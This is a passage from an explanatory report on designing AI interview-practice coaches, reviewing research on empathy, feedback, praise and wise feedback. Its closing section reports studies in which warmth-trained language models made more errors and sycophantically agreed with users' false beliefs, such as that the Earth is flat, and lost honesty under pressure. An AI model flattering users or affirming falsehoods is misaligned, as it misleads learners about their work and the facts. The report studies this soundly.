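Motivational interviewing keeps much of Rogers's manner but steers the conversation towards change. William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed it for people who are ambivalent about changing, at first mainly problem drinkers. The counsellor listens for "change talk", such as a reason to cut down, and reflects it back so that the client hears their own case for change.

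Miller and Rollnick, unlike Rogers, let the counsellor give advice, in a set order. The counsellor asks what the client already knows or thinks, offers information with the client's permission, then asks what the client makes of it. An interview coach could begin by asking the student what an interviewer would have taken from the end of the story. Quite often the student will notice that the story had no ending, and then the coach doesn't need to criticise it. If the student doesn't notice, the coach can ask whether a suggestion would be welcome, explain that interviewers want to know how the conflict turned out, and ask how that fits with what the student was trying to get across. The closing question serves the same purpose as Paula's "no" by letting the student say that the advice misses the point.

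The classic test of confrontation is a small trial by Miller, Benefield and Tonigan, *Enhancing Motivation for Change in Problem Drinking* (1993). They offered 42 problem drinkers a two-session check-up, in which a counsellor assessed their drinking and discussed the results. Some were counselled in a confrontational style, some in a client-centred one, and the rest waited. Drinking fell by more than half overall, with no significant difference between the two styles. But confronted clients argued and resisted more, and the clients who resisted more were drinking more a year later. Across both styles, clients whose counsellors confronted them more also tended to drink more at the one-year follow-up (r = 0.65).

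The 0.65 correlation between confrontation and drinking does not prove that confrontation backfires, though people often cite it as proof. Stubborn clients with worse drinking problems may provoke their counsellors into confronting them. Random assignment guards against this problem only in the comparison between the two counselling styles, which showed no clear difference in drinking. There is firmer evidence that confrontation produced more resistance.

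Clients in both groups heard unwelcome facts about their drinking. The trial varied how counsellors delivered those facts, so it does not give coaches a reason to leave such facts out. *Recognition and Resistance in Early Psychotherapeutic Encounters* (2026), summarising later research on therapy, similarly describes challenging a client as delicate and says the effect may depend on how the therapist introduces the challenge.

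The comparison between drinkers and interview candidates is also limited, because most heavy drinkers know how to drink less but struggle to want to. The anxious student already wants to improve and needs to learn how, so has less reason to resist information. A coach can therefore probably be more direct than a counsellor in an alcohol clinic. Alcohol counselling is a better model when motivation is the obstacle, as when someone keeps putting off practice.

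### The bond between coach and client

Coaching researchers borrowed the concept of the working alliance from psychotherapy, where Fluckiger et al. (2018) use the term for the collaborative side of the relationship as a whole. The alliance depends on shared goals and tasks as well as a bond, so a coach might build a decent one just by working on what the person came for.

*The Relationship between Working Alliance and Client Outcomes in Coaching* (Graßmann, Schölmerich and Schermuly, 2020) combined 27 samples covering 3,563 coaching processes. The average correlation between alliance and outcomes was 0.41, higher than the figure for empathy in therapy. The outcomes included how clients felt and what they had learned, and clients often rated these themselves. A client who enjoyed the coaching may rate both the coach and the outcomes highly, which would raise the correlation even if no one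 had learned more.

*Artificial intelligence vs. human coaches* (Barger, 2025) gives a further reason for doubt. It describes research in which clients' alliance scores stayed roughly level throughout a coaching relationship and had little to do with further progress. One interpretation is that the scores partly reflect a client's general ability to get on with people. If so, making a coach warmer would have less effect than a correlation of 0.41 suggests.

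Randomised trials avoid this problem. De Haan and Nilsson (2023) combined only such trials and found that people who had coaching ended up about 0.6 standard deviations ahead of those who didn't. This is good evidence that coaching by humans helps, but it doesn't show that the relationship is the reason. Barger notes that extra sessions made little difference in the trials beyond a certain point, which is odd if clients benefit mainly from a bond that deepens with time.

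Direct evidence on coaches who challenge their clients is thinner and comes mostly from interviews. Several graduate students in Barger's study remembered a challenge as an important part of their session. When Amal said she would "hopefully" do something, her coach picked up on the word and asked whether she was going to get it done. Yuze's coach asked whether "should" meant "will". Samira tried to deflect a question, as she usually does, and her coach pushed her until she committed to something specific. She described this as being pushed into a corner, and counted making the commitment as something new she had learned to do.

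These coaches challenged how firmly clients meant what they said. None of them had to tell a client that they had performed poorly, which is probably harder to hear. The challenges were specific and drew on the client's own words, so, like good reflections, they showed that the coach had been listening.

### A scripted chatbot that kept up with human coaches

An early and much-cited comparison of AI and human coaching used an AI coach that offered hardly any empathy. Terblanche, Molyn and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing artificial intelligence and human coaching goal attainment efficacy*, reported two ten-month trials with students at a British business school. In one, professional coaches gave students six monthly sessions by video. In the other, students used Coach Vici, a chatbot on the messaging app Telegram. Vici followed a script, asking students to type in their goals, questioning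 how realistic the goals were, and later checking on progress. Each trial had its own control group without coaching.

Students rated their progress towards two goals and how difficult the goals were, and the researchers multiplied the two ratings. The table gives the average scores.

| Group | Students | Start | After six months | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human coach | 94 | 27.7 | 41.3 | 41.2 |
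| Control for human coach | 85 | 26.0 | 33.5 | 37.7 |
| Chatbot | 75 | 26.1 | 39.4 | 41.1 |
| Control for chatbot | 73 | 27.2 | 34.6 | 35.0 |

After six months, both coached groups were significantly ahead of the students without coaching, and they never differed significantly from each other. Terblanche and colleagues suggest that Vici made up for its lack of intelligence by being thorough. It always asked about progress and kept a record, which a human coach may forget to do.

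The match at the end is less impressive than it looks, because human coaching had stopped three months earlier, while students could go on using Vici. By then the human-coached students scored only 3.4 points above their own control group, which is not a significant difference on an ordinary t-test (p is about .17). The chatbot group scored 6.1 points above its controls. The trials also took place in different years, and the chatbot trial, which ran from November 2019 to August 2020, extended into the Covid-19 pandemic. Only 75 of the 134 students assigned to Vici completed every survey, compared with 94 of the 105 assigned a human coach. The chatbot's control group lost just as many, so Vici itself probably didn't cause the dropout.

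Vici is now a historical example because it could not hold an open conversation or judge an answer. But students who used this scripted form reported good progress on their goals, which challenges the view that a coach must first build a deep relationship. Barger cites a similar study of the wellbeing chatbot Wysa, in which users formed little or no working alliance but most still reached their goal of becoming more resilient. However, self-rated progress is a weak measure of skill, and filling in a goal sheet takes less courage than giving a bad answer aloud.

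Later research hasn't shown that one approach is clearly better. *Systematic review exploring human, AI, and hybrid health coaching* (Loughnane, Laiti and colleagues, 2025) found 35 studies of digital health coaching, only seven of them full-scale randomised trials. The studies differed too much in their participants and measures for the researchers to combine the results.

### The AI coach that was a person

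Barger wanted to know how people would respond to an AI coach as capable as a human one. No such system was available in early 2023, so she simulated one. Five experienced coaches conducted all the sessions. Half of the 52 students saw and heard their coach normally over a video call. The other half believed they were talking to an AI, because software replaced the coach's face with a moving avatar and made the voice slightly robotic. The coaches could not see which version the student was getting, and they suspected they knew in only about 7% of sessions.

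Students who thought their coach was human rated the working alliance at 74.5 out of 84, and those who thought it was an AI rated it at 72.7. The difference was not significant (p = .48), but Barger had only about half of the 102 participants she calculated she would need to detect a medium-sized difference. The 95% confidence interval runs from ratings about 7 points higher for the apparent humans to about 3 points higher for the apparent AI. A 7-point difference would be roughly three-quarters of a standard deviation, so the study does not rule out a real preference for humans.

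This result suggests that a coaching conversation can still go well when the coach is labelled "AI" and has a cartoon face and an odd voice. It is not a result about AI itself, and a larger sample would not change that. The label helped some students. Ling said she could skip the small talk and discuss sensitive topics she would not raise with a person, because an AI would be less judgemental. Other students found the technology distracting. Amanda had begun to feel a connection when long pauses reminded her that she was talking to a bot.

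Nam and Choi (2026), in *Coaching presence as the foundation for the working alliance in AI coaching*, studied people using a real system and found a much less favourable response. They interviewed 15 senior human-resources managers at South Korean technology companies before and after a 40-minute session on Hupo, a commercial coaching platform. The managers liked its speed and clear goals but missed what coaches call presence, roughly the coach's moment-to-moment attention to the client. One manager, Joon, said that when he shared something deep, the coach seemed to be "reciting a prepared response". He also heard plenty of good advice but felt no urge to act on it, because it seemed like a decision someone else had made for him.

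Nam and Choi think the results differ because Barger's clients were really talking to expert humans, who could supply presence through the avatar. This is probably the main reason, but there are others. Barger's students brought their own goals, while Nam and Choi's managers chose from three set scenarios, such as a job interview. All the managers had at least 15 years' experience in human resources, and ten had trained as coaches. Those with training noticed the AI coach's faults sooner, whereas those new to coaching at first appreciated its efficiency. Nam, who conducted the interviews, also asked the managers to compare the AI with a human coach. She acknowledges that being a certified coach herself probably made her more alert to presence. The study also has no ratings to compare with Barger's.

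The managers used Hupo in early 2025, and a current model with a better voice might have drawn fewer complaints about stiffness. A better voice would not necessarily fix Joon's other complaint, because a client who is handed a finished plan may still not feel that it is theirs. Asking what the client thinks before offering advice, as in motivational interviewing, addresses that problem more directly than extra sympathy would.

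### How much empathy is enough?

The research gives designers more guidance on when to express empathy than on how much to use. The best moment is when the learner has shown a feeling. Elliott and colleagues advise therapists to reflect when clients express emotion while describing their troubles, and to match how strongly they express it. A student who says "I hated that question" gives the coach a reason to respond with empathy. When a student has answered calmly and is waiting for comments, the coach has no such cue, and starting with a remark about how stressful interviews can be might even suggest that the student seemed stressed.

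Warmth that doesn't fit the moment can put people off. Amal, whose coach was visibly human, complained that the coach kept smiling, even when Amal mentioned having physical therapy. A cheerful tone or an exclamation mark in software can have the same effect.

One sentence is a sensible default for an empathic reply during practice. None of these studies compared different lengths, so this is a judgement based on the finding that more frequent or elaborate reflections did not help clients in therapy, and on the learner's need to hold the correction in mind as well. The sentence should mention something the learner said, because "that sounds hard" would fit almost any answer. If the coach is guessing at a feeling the learner has not named, the reply should sound like a guess. Elliott and colleagues recommend more caution the further a reflection goes beyond what the client said, and they advise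 therapists to treat lukewarm agreement as a sign that they have missed the point.

For the student who hated the question, a coach might say:

> You sounded fine until you got to your teammate's reaction, and then you sped up. Was that the part you hated, or was it something else?

This reply shows close attention without praise or general sympathy. It also lets the student correct the coach before receiving any correction. A longer reply makes sense when the feeling itself is the obstacle, for example when a student is too upset to try again. The coach can then wait a turn or two, as long as it still gives the correction.

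Developers can write these rules into a coach's instructions by describing when and how to acknowledge a feeling. This is safer than telling the model to be as warm as possible, because making a model warmer in general can make it less accurate.

### When the learner needs a person

A coach that people find easy to talk to will sometimes hear things that have nothing to do with practice. Ling's remark about sensitive topics is only partly good news for an interview coach, because a student may mention in the middle of an answer that they have barely slept for a month and don't see the point of anything. The more empathy a developer builds in, the more carefully they need to plan for such disclosures.

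Helping with ordinary nerves is part of an AI coach's work. The coach should suggest a counsellor or doctor when distress spreads beyond what the student is practising, for instance if the student has panic attacks on ordinary days, can't keep up with daily life or keeps returning to a traumatic event. If a student hints at suicide or self-harm, the coach should refer them to a person immediately. Hullinger and DiGirolamo's comparison with an athletic trainer applies here, because a trainer who sees signs of an injury refers the athlete without trying a gentler exercise first.

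At that point the coach should stop the practice and say plainly what it is:

> I'm stopping the interview practice because what you've just told me matters more. I'm a practice program, and you deserve to talk to a person about this. Are you safe right now? If you aren't sure, please call emergency services or a crisis line. If you are safe, I can show you how to reach the counselling service today.

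The developer has to supply working contact details for the user's country and decide beforehand whether anyone at the university will be alerted. Students should know what was decided before they start. Otherwise, they may wrongly assume that someone is watching over them, or say less because they fear being monitored.

In non-emergencies, Nam and Choi suggest reserving human coaches for emotional matters such as stress and the risk of burnout, and using AI for short, repeatable exercises such as rehearsals. Their interviews covered only one product and did not test this division of work, but it fits what the managers liked and disliked.

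The boundary between coaching and therapy also has legal consequences. In August 2025 Illinois enacted the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which prohibits anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed therapists may use AI for administrative work, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions or hold therapeutic conversations with clients. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000. The same year, Nevada barred companies from presenting an AI system as able to provide mental health care.

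The Illinois act defines therapy broadly, as services to diagnose, treat or improve a person's mental or behavioural health. It exempts publicly available self-help and educational materials that don't claim to be therapy. A coach that teaches people to finish their interview answers probably doesn't count as therapy under the act. It may count if its maker advertises it as a treatment for social anxiety, even though a fall in anxiety was the clearest change Zhang and colleagues measured in their students.

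## How to write criticism that improves the next attempt

Even a coach that listens well eventually has to tell a student what is wrong with their work, for example that a story has no ending. The wording matters for the student's next attempt as well as their mood, because feedback quite often makes people perform worse.

### Why feedback can backfire

In *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (1996), Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi combined 131 studies, with 12,652 participants, that compared people who received feedback on a task with people who didn't. *The Power of Feedback* (Hattie and Timperley, 2007) gives the average benefit as 0.38 standard deviations, enough to put a typical person with feedback ahead of about 65% of people without it. But it also reports that 32% of the 470 effects it counts were negative. *Feedback Interventions*, a shorter article by Kluger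 and DeNisi from 1998, puts the negative share at more than a third of 607 comparisons. Some of these negative results are probably due to chance, since a small study of mildly helpful feedback will sometimes find a negative effect.

Kluger and DeNisi found no evidence that negative and positive feedback differ in their average effect on performance, so a coach can't avoid the problem just by being positive.

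One theory explains the mixed results of feedback through attention. People compare feedback with a goal and try to close any gap they notice. They can attend to only a few gaps at once, and feedback changes which ones they attend to. A student who hears "your answer had no ending" will probably think about the ending. A student who hears "you ramble" may think about being a rambler, which leaves less attention for the next answer and stirs up feelings that interfere with it. The theory predicts that feedback helps less as it moves attention away from the task and towards the self.

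Hattie and Timperley point out that students can also close the gap between their work and the goal without improving, by abandoning the goal, making it vaguer or lowering it. The student with the unfinished story could decide that interviews are a poor way to choose people, or that three minutes is an acceptable length.

The table gives average effects from Kluger and DeNisi's meta-analysis, in standard deviations, as Hattie and Timperley report them.

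| Feature | Effect when present | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | 0.09 | 0.34 without praise |
| Feedback designed to discourage | −0.14 | 0.33 for other feedback |
| High threat to self-esteem | 0.08 | 0.47 for low threat |
| Very complex task | 0.03 | 0.55 for a simple task |
| Information about change since earlier attempts | 0.55 | 0.28 without it |
| Difficult goals | 0.51 | 0.30 for easy or "do your best" goals |
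| Feedback from a computer | 0.41 | 0.23 from other sources |

The figures for praise and threat fit the theory, but they come from comparing studies that also differed in their tasks and participants. They are therefore weaker evidence than an experiment that varied only the praise.

The figure for complex tasks is discouraging for interview practice, since answering an open question aloud is complex. Kluger and DeNisi remark that the people who most need feedback may benefit least from the usual kind. A coach might avoid this problem by making the task smaller, such as having the student practise only the last two sentences. Their theory also deals mainly with motivation rather than learning. If a student has never heard that interviewers want a result, telling them is likely to help, however they feel about it.

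Computers did well in these studies, perhaps because people don't feel judged by them. But the computers in research from 1996 or earlier couldn't chat about a student's nerves. An AI coach with a name and a sympathetic voice may lose some of that advantage.

Kluger and DeNisi also criticise an influential 1956 review for treating the fact that people like feedback as a sign that it improves performance. It is easy to make the same mistake about the anxious students who asked the interview robot for criticism and the trainee discussion leaders who preferred the version with AI feedback.

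### What the feedback is about

Hattie and Timperley think good feedback tells learners what they are aiming for, how they are doing and what to do next. They sort feedback into four levels by what it is about. The examples below show how each level might sound to the student with the unfinished story.

| Level | Subject | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Whether the work is correct or complete | "You didn't say how the conflict ended." |
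| Process | The method behind the work | "Most of your time went on background. Choose your last sentence first, then build up to it." |
| Self-regulation | How learners check and direct their own work | "Before you stop, ask yourself whether a stranger would know how it turned out." |
| Person | The learner | "You're a great communicator." |

Hattie and Timperley consider comments about the person the least effective because they contain little that a learner can use. Comments on the task help people learn something new but often don't help with other tasks. In one experiment they cite, students improved only on the questions they had received feedback about. Similarly, our student might add an ending to the teammate story and then leave the next story unfinished. Hattie and Timperley therefore recommend moving from feedback on the task to feedback on the process, and then to feedback on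 self-regulation.

Feedback reportedly does the most good when learners thought they were right and turn out to be wrong. Learners who were unsure and got it wrong tend to ignore feedback and need teaching instead. A coach can tell which case applies by asking, "How do you think that went?" If the student says it went well, pointing out a flaw such as a missing ending will tell them something useful. If the student says, "I had no idea what they wanted," the coach should explain what a good answer contains, perhaps with an example, before criticising anything.

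*The Power of Feedback Revisited* (Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie, 2020) recalculated the average benefit of feedback from 435 educational studies with more than 61,000 participants. The average was 0.55 standard deviations, or 0.48 after removing 35 extreme values, which included a few implausible effects larger than 10 from research on music as a reward. Hattie and Timperley had earlier reported an average of 0.79. In studies with a control group, the new average was 0.42, and 17% of all the effects were negative. The results varied far more than chance would explain, so the average is a poor guide to the effect of any particular kind of feedback.

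Feedback was much more effective when it contained more information. Rewards and punishments, which give learners almost no information about the task, had an average effect of 0.24. Corrective feedback, which typically shows what was right or wrong and gives the correct answer, averaged 0.46. Feedback that also helped learners monitor their own attention, emotions or motivation averaged 0.99. Wisniewski and colleagues think students gain most when they understand why they made a mistake and how to avoid it next time.

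The 0.99 effect is probably too high to expect from a coach. It rests on 42 effects, and the researchers classified the feedback from the abstracts of the original papers. Programmes that give such rich feedback may also include more teaching. The general pattern, that richer feedback works better, is more secure. *The Future of Feedback* (Meyer, Köller and colleagues, 2026), a report from a workshop of 50 researchers, also notes that explanations, hints and worked examples outperform marking answers right or wrong. Some participants warned that the meta-analyses could be biased or rest on studies that were too small.

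A coach should probably use extra words to explain one problem well rather than to add more comments. In an experiment described by Hattie and Timperley, students who received only the correct answer did better later than students who also heard why each of the other options was wrong.

### Praise and the feedback sandwich

People like praise. In a survey of adolescents cited by Hattie and Timperley, 64% wanted quiet, private praise for success in schoolwork, 26% wanted loud, public praise, and only 10% wanted the teacher to say nothing. Positive feedback can also make people more likely to return to an activity, which matters when using a coach is voluntary.

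Whether praise helps people learn is much less clear. Ruth Butler found in 1988 that written comments led to learning gains only when they came without praise or a mark. Praise may distract the learner from the comment. Meyer and colleagues report that it can also reduce engagement when it implies that the learner has already reached the goal.

Learners may also take praise as an insult. In experiments from 1979, older students took praise after a success as a sign that the teacher thought they had little ability. When a teacher criticised a failure and stayed neutral about a success, these students concluded that the teacher rated them highly. Younger children drew the opposite conclusions. This may help explain why some of the robot's adult students found its constant encouragement irritating, since praise for merely finishing a sentence implies low expectations.

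It also matters what the praise is for. In six studies by Claudia Mueller and Carol Dweck in 1998, elementary-school pupils who were praised for ability enjoyed the tasks less after a failure and reported doing worse. Meyer and colleagues conclude that praise can support motivation when it recognises something learners control, such as effort or strategy, or shows them that they are making progress.

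Specific praise, such as "You were right to mention taking your teammate aside," tells the student which part of the answer to keep, whereas "Great answer" does not. A developer could instruct an AI coach to praise only what it can point to in the student's words, which would also limit language models' tendency to praise too much.

The "feedback sandwich" places a criticism between two pieces of praise. People trusted the robot Pepper when it used one to comment on their speeches, but no comparison group heard the same criticism without the praise. There is better evidence about opening with praise. In *The mentor's dilemma*, Cohen, Steele and Ross (1999) gave Black and White undergraduates detailed and largely negative comments on an essay, apparently from a White reviewer. Some students received only the criticism, and others received general praise first. According to *Breaking the Cycle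 of Mistrust* (Yeager, Purdie-Vaughns and colleagues, 2014), the praise did not improve Black students' reactions to the criticism.

The experiment gives little support to the common belief that a compliment makes criticism easier to accept. But it doesn't rule out sandwiching criticism between compliments, because it measured students' motivation and suspicions of bias and didn't test whether they wrote better essays afterwards.

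### High standards and a reason for confidence

Cohen and colleagues also tried introducing the criticism by telling some students that the reviewer was applying high standards and believed they could meet them. This approach, now called wise feedback, made Black students less likely to suspect the reviewer of bias and more motivated to revise. White students' reactions didn't change.

Telling students that the critic has high standards and believes they can meet them may help because criticism is ambiguous. A Black student who reads a page of objections from a White reviewer has to consider whether the reviewer is prejudiced, and the message gives a better explanation. Both parts seem necessary, since in later experiments motivation didn't improve when students heard only about the standards or only that they could do better. Students who hear only that they can do better may think the critic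 expects them to go from terrible to mediocre.

Yeager and colleagues tested the approach in real classrooms. In their first study, 44 seventh-graders, half Black and half White, wrote essays about a personal hero. Their teachers, all White, commented on the drafts as usual. Researchers then attached a handwritten note from the teacher to each essay. In one version, the teacher explained the comments by saying, "I have very high expectations and I know that you can reach them." In the other, the teacher said only that the comments were meant as feedback. Researchers assigned the notes at random, and the teachers didn't know which pupils received which version.

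Among Black pupils, seven of the 11 who received the wise note revised their essays (64%), compared with three of the 11 who received the neutral note (27%). The figures for White pupils were 82% and 64%. With groups this small, a Fisher's exact test on the counts for Black pupils gives a p-value of about .20. The difference becomes significant (p = .045) when the analysis adjusts for gender, teacher and the quality of the first draft.

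The next year, the researchers repeated the experiment with another 44 pupils, but the teachers now required a revision. Teachers scored the new essays out of 15 without knowing which note each pupil had received. After similar adjustments, Black pupils averaged 11.9 with the wise note and 9.5 with the neutral one. White pupils averaged 12.2 and 11.3, not a significant difference. The most relevant result for a coach is that pupils of both races used the criticism more when they received the wise note, making about 5.5 of their teachers' suggested corrections on average, compared with 2.2.

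The wise note seemed to help Black pupils more, especially those who had little trust in their school. But the overall difference in benefit between Black and White pupils was not statistically significant in either study, and the samples were small, so it is unclear whether the note works mainly for people who fear prejudice.

A follow-up by Yeager et al. (2017) reported much larger consequences. According to the UT Austin College of Liberal Arts, discipline incidents fell the following year and college enrolment rose more than five years later. These would be surprisingly large effects for one sentence on one essay. The Society for Research in Child Development describes the experiment as a pilot with 88 pupils, so the result needs a much larger trial before anyone relies on it.

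*Wise feedback and trust in higher education* randomly assigned 94 undergraduates to a wise or a neutral message and did not replicate the benefit found in earlier studies. The students already trusted their instructors and university, which may have left little for the message to improve. The first studies, with 44 pupils each, may also have overestimated the benefit.

### Can software say "I know you can do this"?

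None of these studies used software as the critic. An AI coach could easily add the wise sentence to every correction, but learners would have to believe it for it to work. For this reason, Yeager and colleagues recruited only pupils with B and C averages. They expected pupils with Ds and Fs to find the note insincere, because the teacher had no grounds for high hopes, and thought A students might see little left to improve.

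The teachers wrote their notes expressing confidence without knowing which pupils would get them. So a message can work even if it wasn't written with a particular learner in mind, provided the learner finds it plausible. The pupils probably found the notes plausible because their teacher had known them for months and would read the next draft. A student who opened an interview app ten minutes ago knows that the app has only one of their answers to go on, and may guess that it gives everybody the same message.

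Meyer and colleagues similarly worry that learners may find praise from AI less authentic. They also cite recent studies in which students seemed to judge feedback more by the credibility of its source than by its quality. Software can still give useful feedback without expressing any faith in the learner. *Automated feedback and writing*, a meta-analysis of 20 studies, found that automated feedback improved writing by an average of 0.55 standard deviations.

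An AI coach can replace the statement of belief with evidence. If it has a record of earlier sessions, it might say:

> You ended yesterday's answer about the lab report with a clear result, so you already know how to write the kind of ending this story needs.

The student can check a comment that compares the answer with an earlier attempt, and such comparisons were associated with larger benefits in Kluger and DeNisi's analysis. In a first session, the coach has no record of earlier attempts and should claim less. Saying "This is a one-sentence fix" gives the student a reason for optimism that doesn't depend on who is speaking. People can also supply the high standard, such as a university careers office that has written down what local recruiters look for.

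Feedback from software can still raise the suspicion that wise feedback was meant to address. The non-native English speaker whose interview tool labeled her unsure thought the label was wrong. If an AI coach makes this mistake, assuring her that she can meet its standards won't help, because she has good reason to doubt them.

### Five steps for one correction

A coach can turn most of this research into a short routine.

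1. Name one gap between the answer and a standard the learner already knows. Kluger and DeNisi advise tying feedback to goals set beforehand, because this keeps attention on the task. The coach should therefore explain what a good answer contains before the student gives one.
2. Point to the learner's own words. This proves that the coach was listening and lets the learner object if it misheard.
3. Explain the effect on the listener. "An interviewer can't tell whether it worked" gives a reason that applies to other stories as well, and it directs attention to the interviewer instead of the student's character.
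4. Offer one change, small enough to make straight away.
5. Invite another try. Meyer and colleagues note that many students never engage with the feedback they receive, and a second attempt gives them an immediate reason to.

*ClassMind* (Qu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a coach for teachers that follows several of the same steps. Its design drew on a review of research on classroom observation, a survey of 75 teachers and interviews with six educators. The system links its comments to professional standards and to moments in a recording of the lesson, and suggests practical changes in a supportive tone. The survey and interviews show what teachers want from feedback, which is weaker evidence than improved lessons would be.

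Suppose the coach told the student at the start that a good answer explains the problem, what the student did and how it ended. The student finishes with, "So I took them aside and asked what was going on. And, yeah, it was a rough semester." The coach could reply:

> Let's start with the ending, since a good answer includes how the conflict turned out. You stopped at "I took them aside and asked what was going on." That was a sensible thing to do, but an interviewer can't tell whether it worked. You could add one sentence about what your teammate did next. Want to try just that last part again?

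The answer was also far too long, and the coach hasn't mentioned it. "Let's start with" avoids implying that everything else was fine. The coach starts with the ending because even a short answer would fail without one, and can deal with the length once the student has fixed the ending.

If the student now says, "They told me their dad was ill, so we swapped tasks and handed it in on time," the coach should mention the change by saying, "Now I know it worked." It can then ask for the whole story in ninety seconds. On the next question, it might ask, "What will your last sentence be?" before the student begins, and later stop asking. This gradually reduces the coach's help and moves the student from fixing one answer to checking their own answers.

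The routine needs exceptions. If the answer met the standard, the coach should say so and move on, because a coach that must always find a gap will invent one when there is none. If the criticism is a matter of taste, such as whether a joke was a good idea, the coach should say that interviewers' opinions differ.

Developers can write these steps into the coach's instructions. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models' Educational Feedback in Higher Education*, Agostini and Picasso (2026) asked seven models from 2024 to assess teaching plans and justify each mark with specific references to the student's work and the marking criteria. They concluded that models can produce well-structured feedback when given clear context and instructions.

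### The same correction done badly

A coach told only to be encouraging and constructive might produce this:

> Amazing job, you're a natural storyteller! Your answer was a little unfocused, though. You could work on your structure, your confidence and being more concise. Other candidates usually get to the point faster. But I know you'll be brilliant on the day! Ready for the next question?

"Amazing job" is untrue. "You're a natural storyteller" praises the student's talent, which can leave them discouraged when they next do badly. It also contradicts the rest of the reply, so a careful student will stop believing either the praise or the rest of the reply.

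"A little unfocused" is a judgement without a standard or an example, so the student can't tell whether it refers to the long background, the missing ending or the talk with the teammate.

The next sentence lists three faults without explaining how to fix any of them. "Confidence" is the worst of these, because an anxious student already knows they lack it and can't produce more in the next ninety seconds.

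The remark about other candidates, whom the coach has probably not heard, makes the student think about rank. Kluger and DeNisi distinguish asking "how well am I doing relative to other people?" from asking how to do the task better. Only the second question helps the student find an ending for the story.

"I know you'll be brilliant on the day" resembles wise feedback but includes no standard and no evidence from the student's work. It also suggests that the student is ready, which gives them a reason to stop practising. The coach then moves to the next question without mentioning that the story had no ending or giving the student a chance to use any of the advice.

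## Keeping a warm model honest

A good routine for giving criticism still fails if the language model using it misses a flaw or leaves it out to keep the feedback pleasant. Researchers have looked for these failures by comparing warmer and colder versions of the same model, and by checking model-written feedback against the work it describes.

### Five models retrained to sound warmer

The main experiment comes from Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, published in *Nature*. They took 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite each of the 3,667 replies in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts unchanged. They then trained Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o to imitate the warmer replies. Human raters confirmed that the retrained models seemed warmer.

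The researchers gave the original and warm versions four tests with known answers. They used 500 questions from each test except Disinfo, which has only 125.

| Test | Subject | Rise in errors after warmth training (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| Disinfo | Conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 4.9 |

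The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the test. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.43 percentage points on average.

The researchers then added personal remarks to the same questions. When the user expressed sadness, the gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. Anger and happiness made no significant difference, and the gap shrank to 5.24 points when the user looked up to the model. When the user stated a wrong belief, such as that London is the capital of France, the warm models had an error rate 11 points higher than the originals. In one of the paper's examples, a user says they feel down and think the Earth is flat, and the warm model expresses sympathy and agrees that it is flat.

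An anxious student may well sound sad and also believe that a poor answer went well. When an emotional remark and a wrong belief appeared together, the gap was 12.1 points.

To check the effect of retraining itself, the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models consistently made fewer errors than the warm models, with error rates ranging from 13 points below the originals' to 3 points above. Apart from a drop in knowledge for the smallest model, the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests would probably have missed the problem.

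Most people who build a coach ask for warmth in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, rather than retraining a model. Ibrahim and colleagues tried this with three models and found a weaker and less consistent effect than with retraining. But when users stated wrong beliefs, accuracy still fell by up to 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b.

### Why the abstract gives larger numbers

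The paper's abstract says warm models made 10 to 30 percentage points more errors, but the averages above are all below 13. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The range probably describes the worst combinations of model, test and added remark, since an average of 7.43 across five models and four tests could include much larger gaps in some of them.

The university's press release, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026), adds to the confusion by reporting "between 10 and 30 per cent more mistakes", which is different from a rise in percentage points. If a model gets 20% of questions wrong, a rise of 10 percentage points takes it to 30%, but a rise of 10 per cent takes it only to 22%. In relative terms the average rise was about 60%, because the original models made few errors on some tests. For someone planning a coach, the best guide is the average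 rise in percentage points, which was about 7 for an ordinary question and 11 or 12 for a learner who is sad or mistaken.

### Was warmth the cause?

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute Ibrahim and colleagues' conclusion. They point out that Ibrahim and colleagues never trained a model on the conversations with the original replies. Shi and colleagues did this with three small models, using 15,870 conversations from the same public collection, and found that the original replies did at least as much damage as the warm ones. One model, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, fell from 82% to 55% on a mathematics test after training on the original replies and to 59% after training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute the declines to the mismatch between long chats and short test questions.

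This is good evidence that retraining can harm a model without added warmth, but it doesn't fully rule out warmth as a cause. The cold models in the Nature study learned from the same conversations as the warm ones and mostly kept their accuracy.

Shi and colleagues' second experiment also suggests that warmth itself does some harm. They built a smaller training set that matched the tests, then wrote one version with warm replies throughout and another with the tone suited to the task: direct for mathematics, firm where a user was wrong, and warm for emotional support. Warm training now did little harm to factual recall. But all three models did worse on an honesty test, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it says when asked neutrally.

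| Model | Honesty before training | Warm replies throughout | Tone suited to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen3-8B | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small version) | 68% | 55% | 62% |

The version with varied tones did better than the uniformly warm one every time, but two of the three models still ended up less honest than they started.

Shi and colleagues also found that emotional remarks don't always make a model more agreeable. When they added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to test questions, honesty scores rose for both models, with or without the extra training. Medical reasoning scores usually fell. The ordinary Llama model's score dropped from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes answered these questions by pointing people to crisis services. A coach could make a similar mistake by treating ordinary nerves as an emergency and failing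 to give the correction.

### Do newer models still give way?

The Nature study tested models from 2024 on questions with factual answers, which many of a coach's judgements don't have. Ibrahim and colleagues report early signs that warm models also affirmed users too readily when giving personal advice, but giving advice is still quite different from judging a performance.

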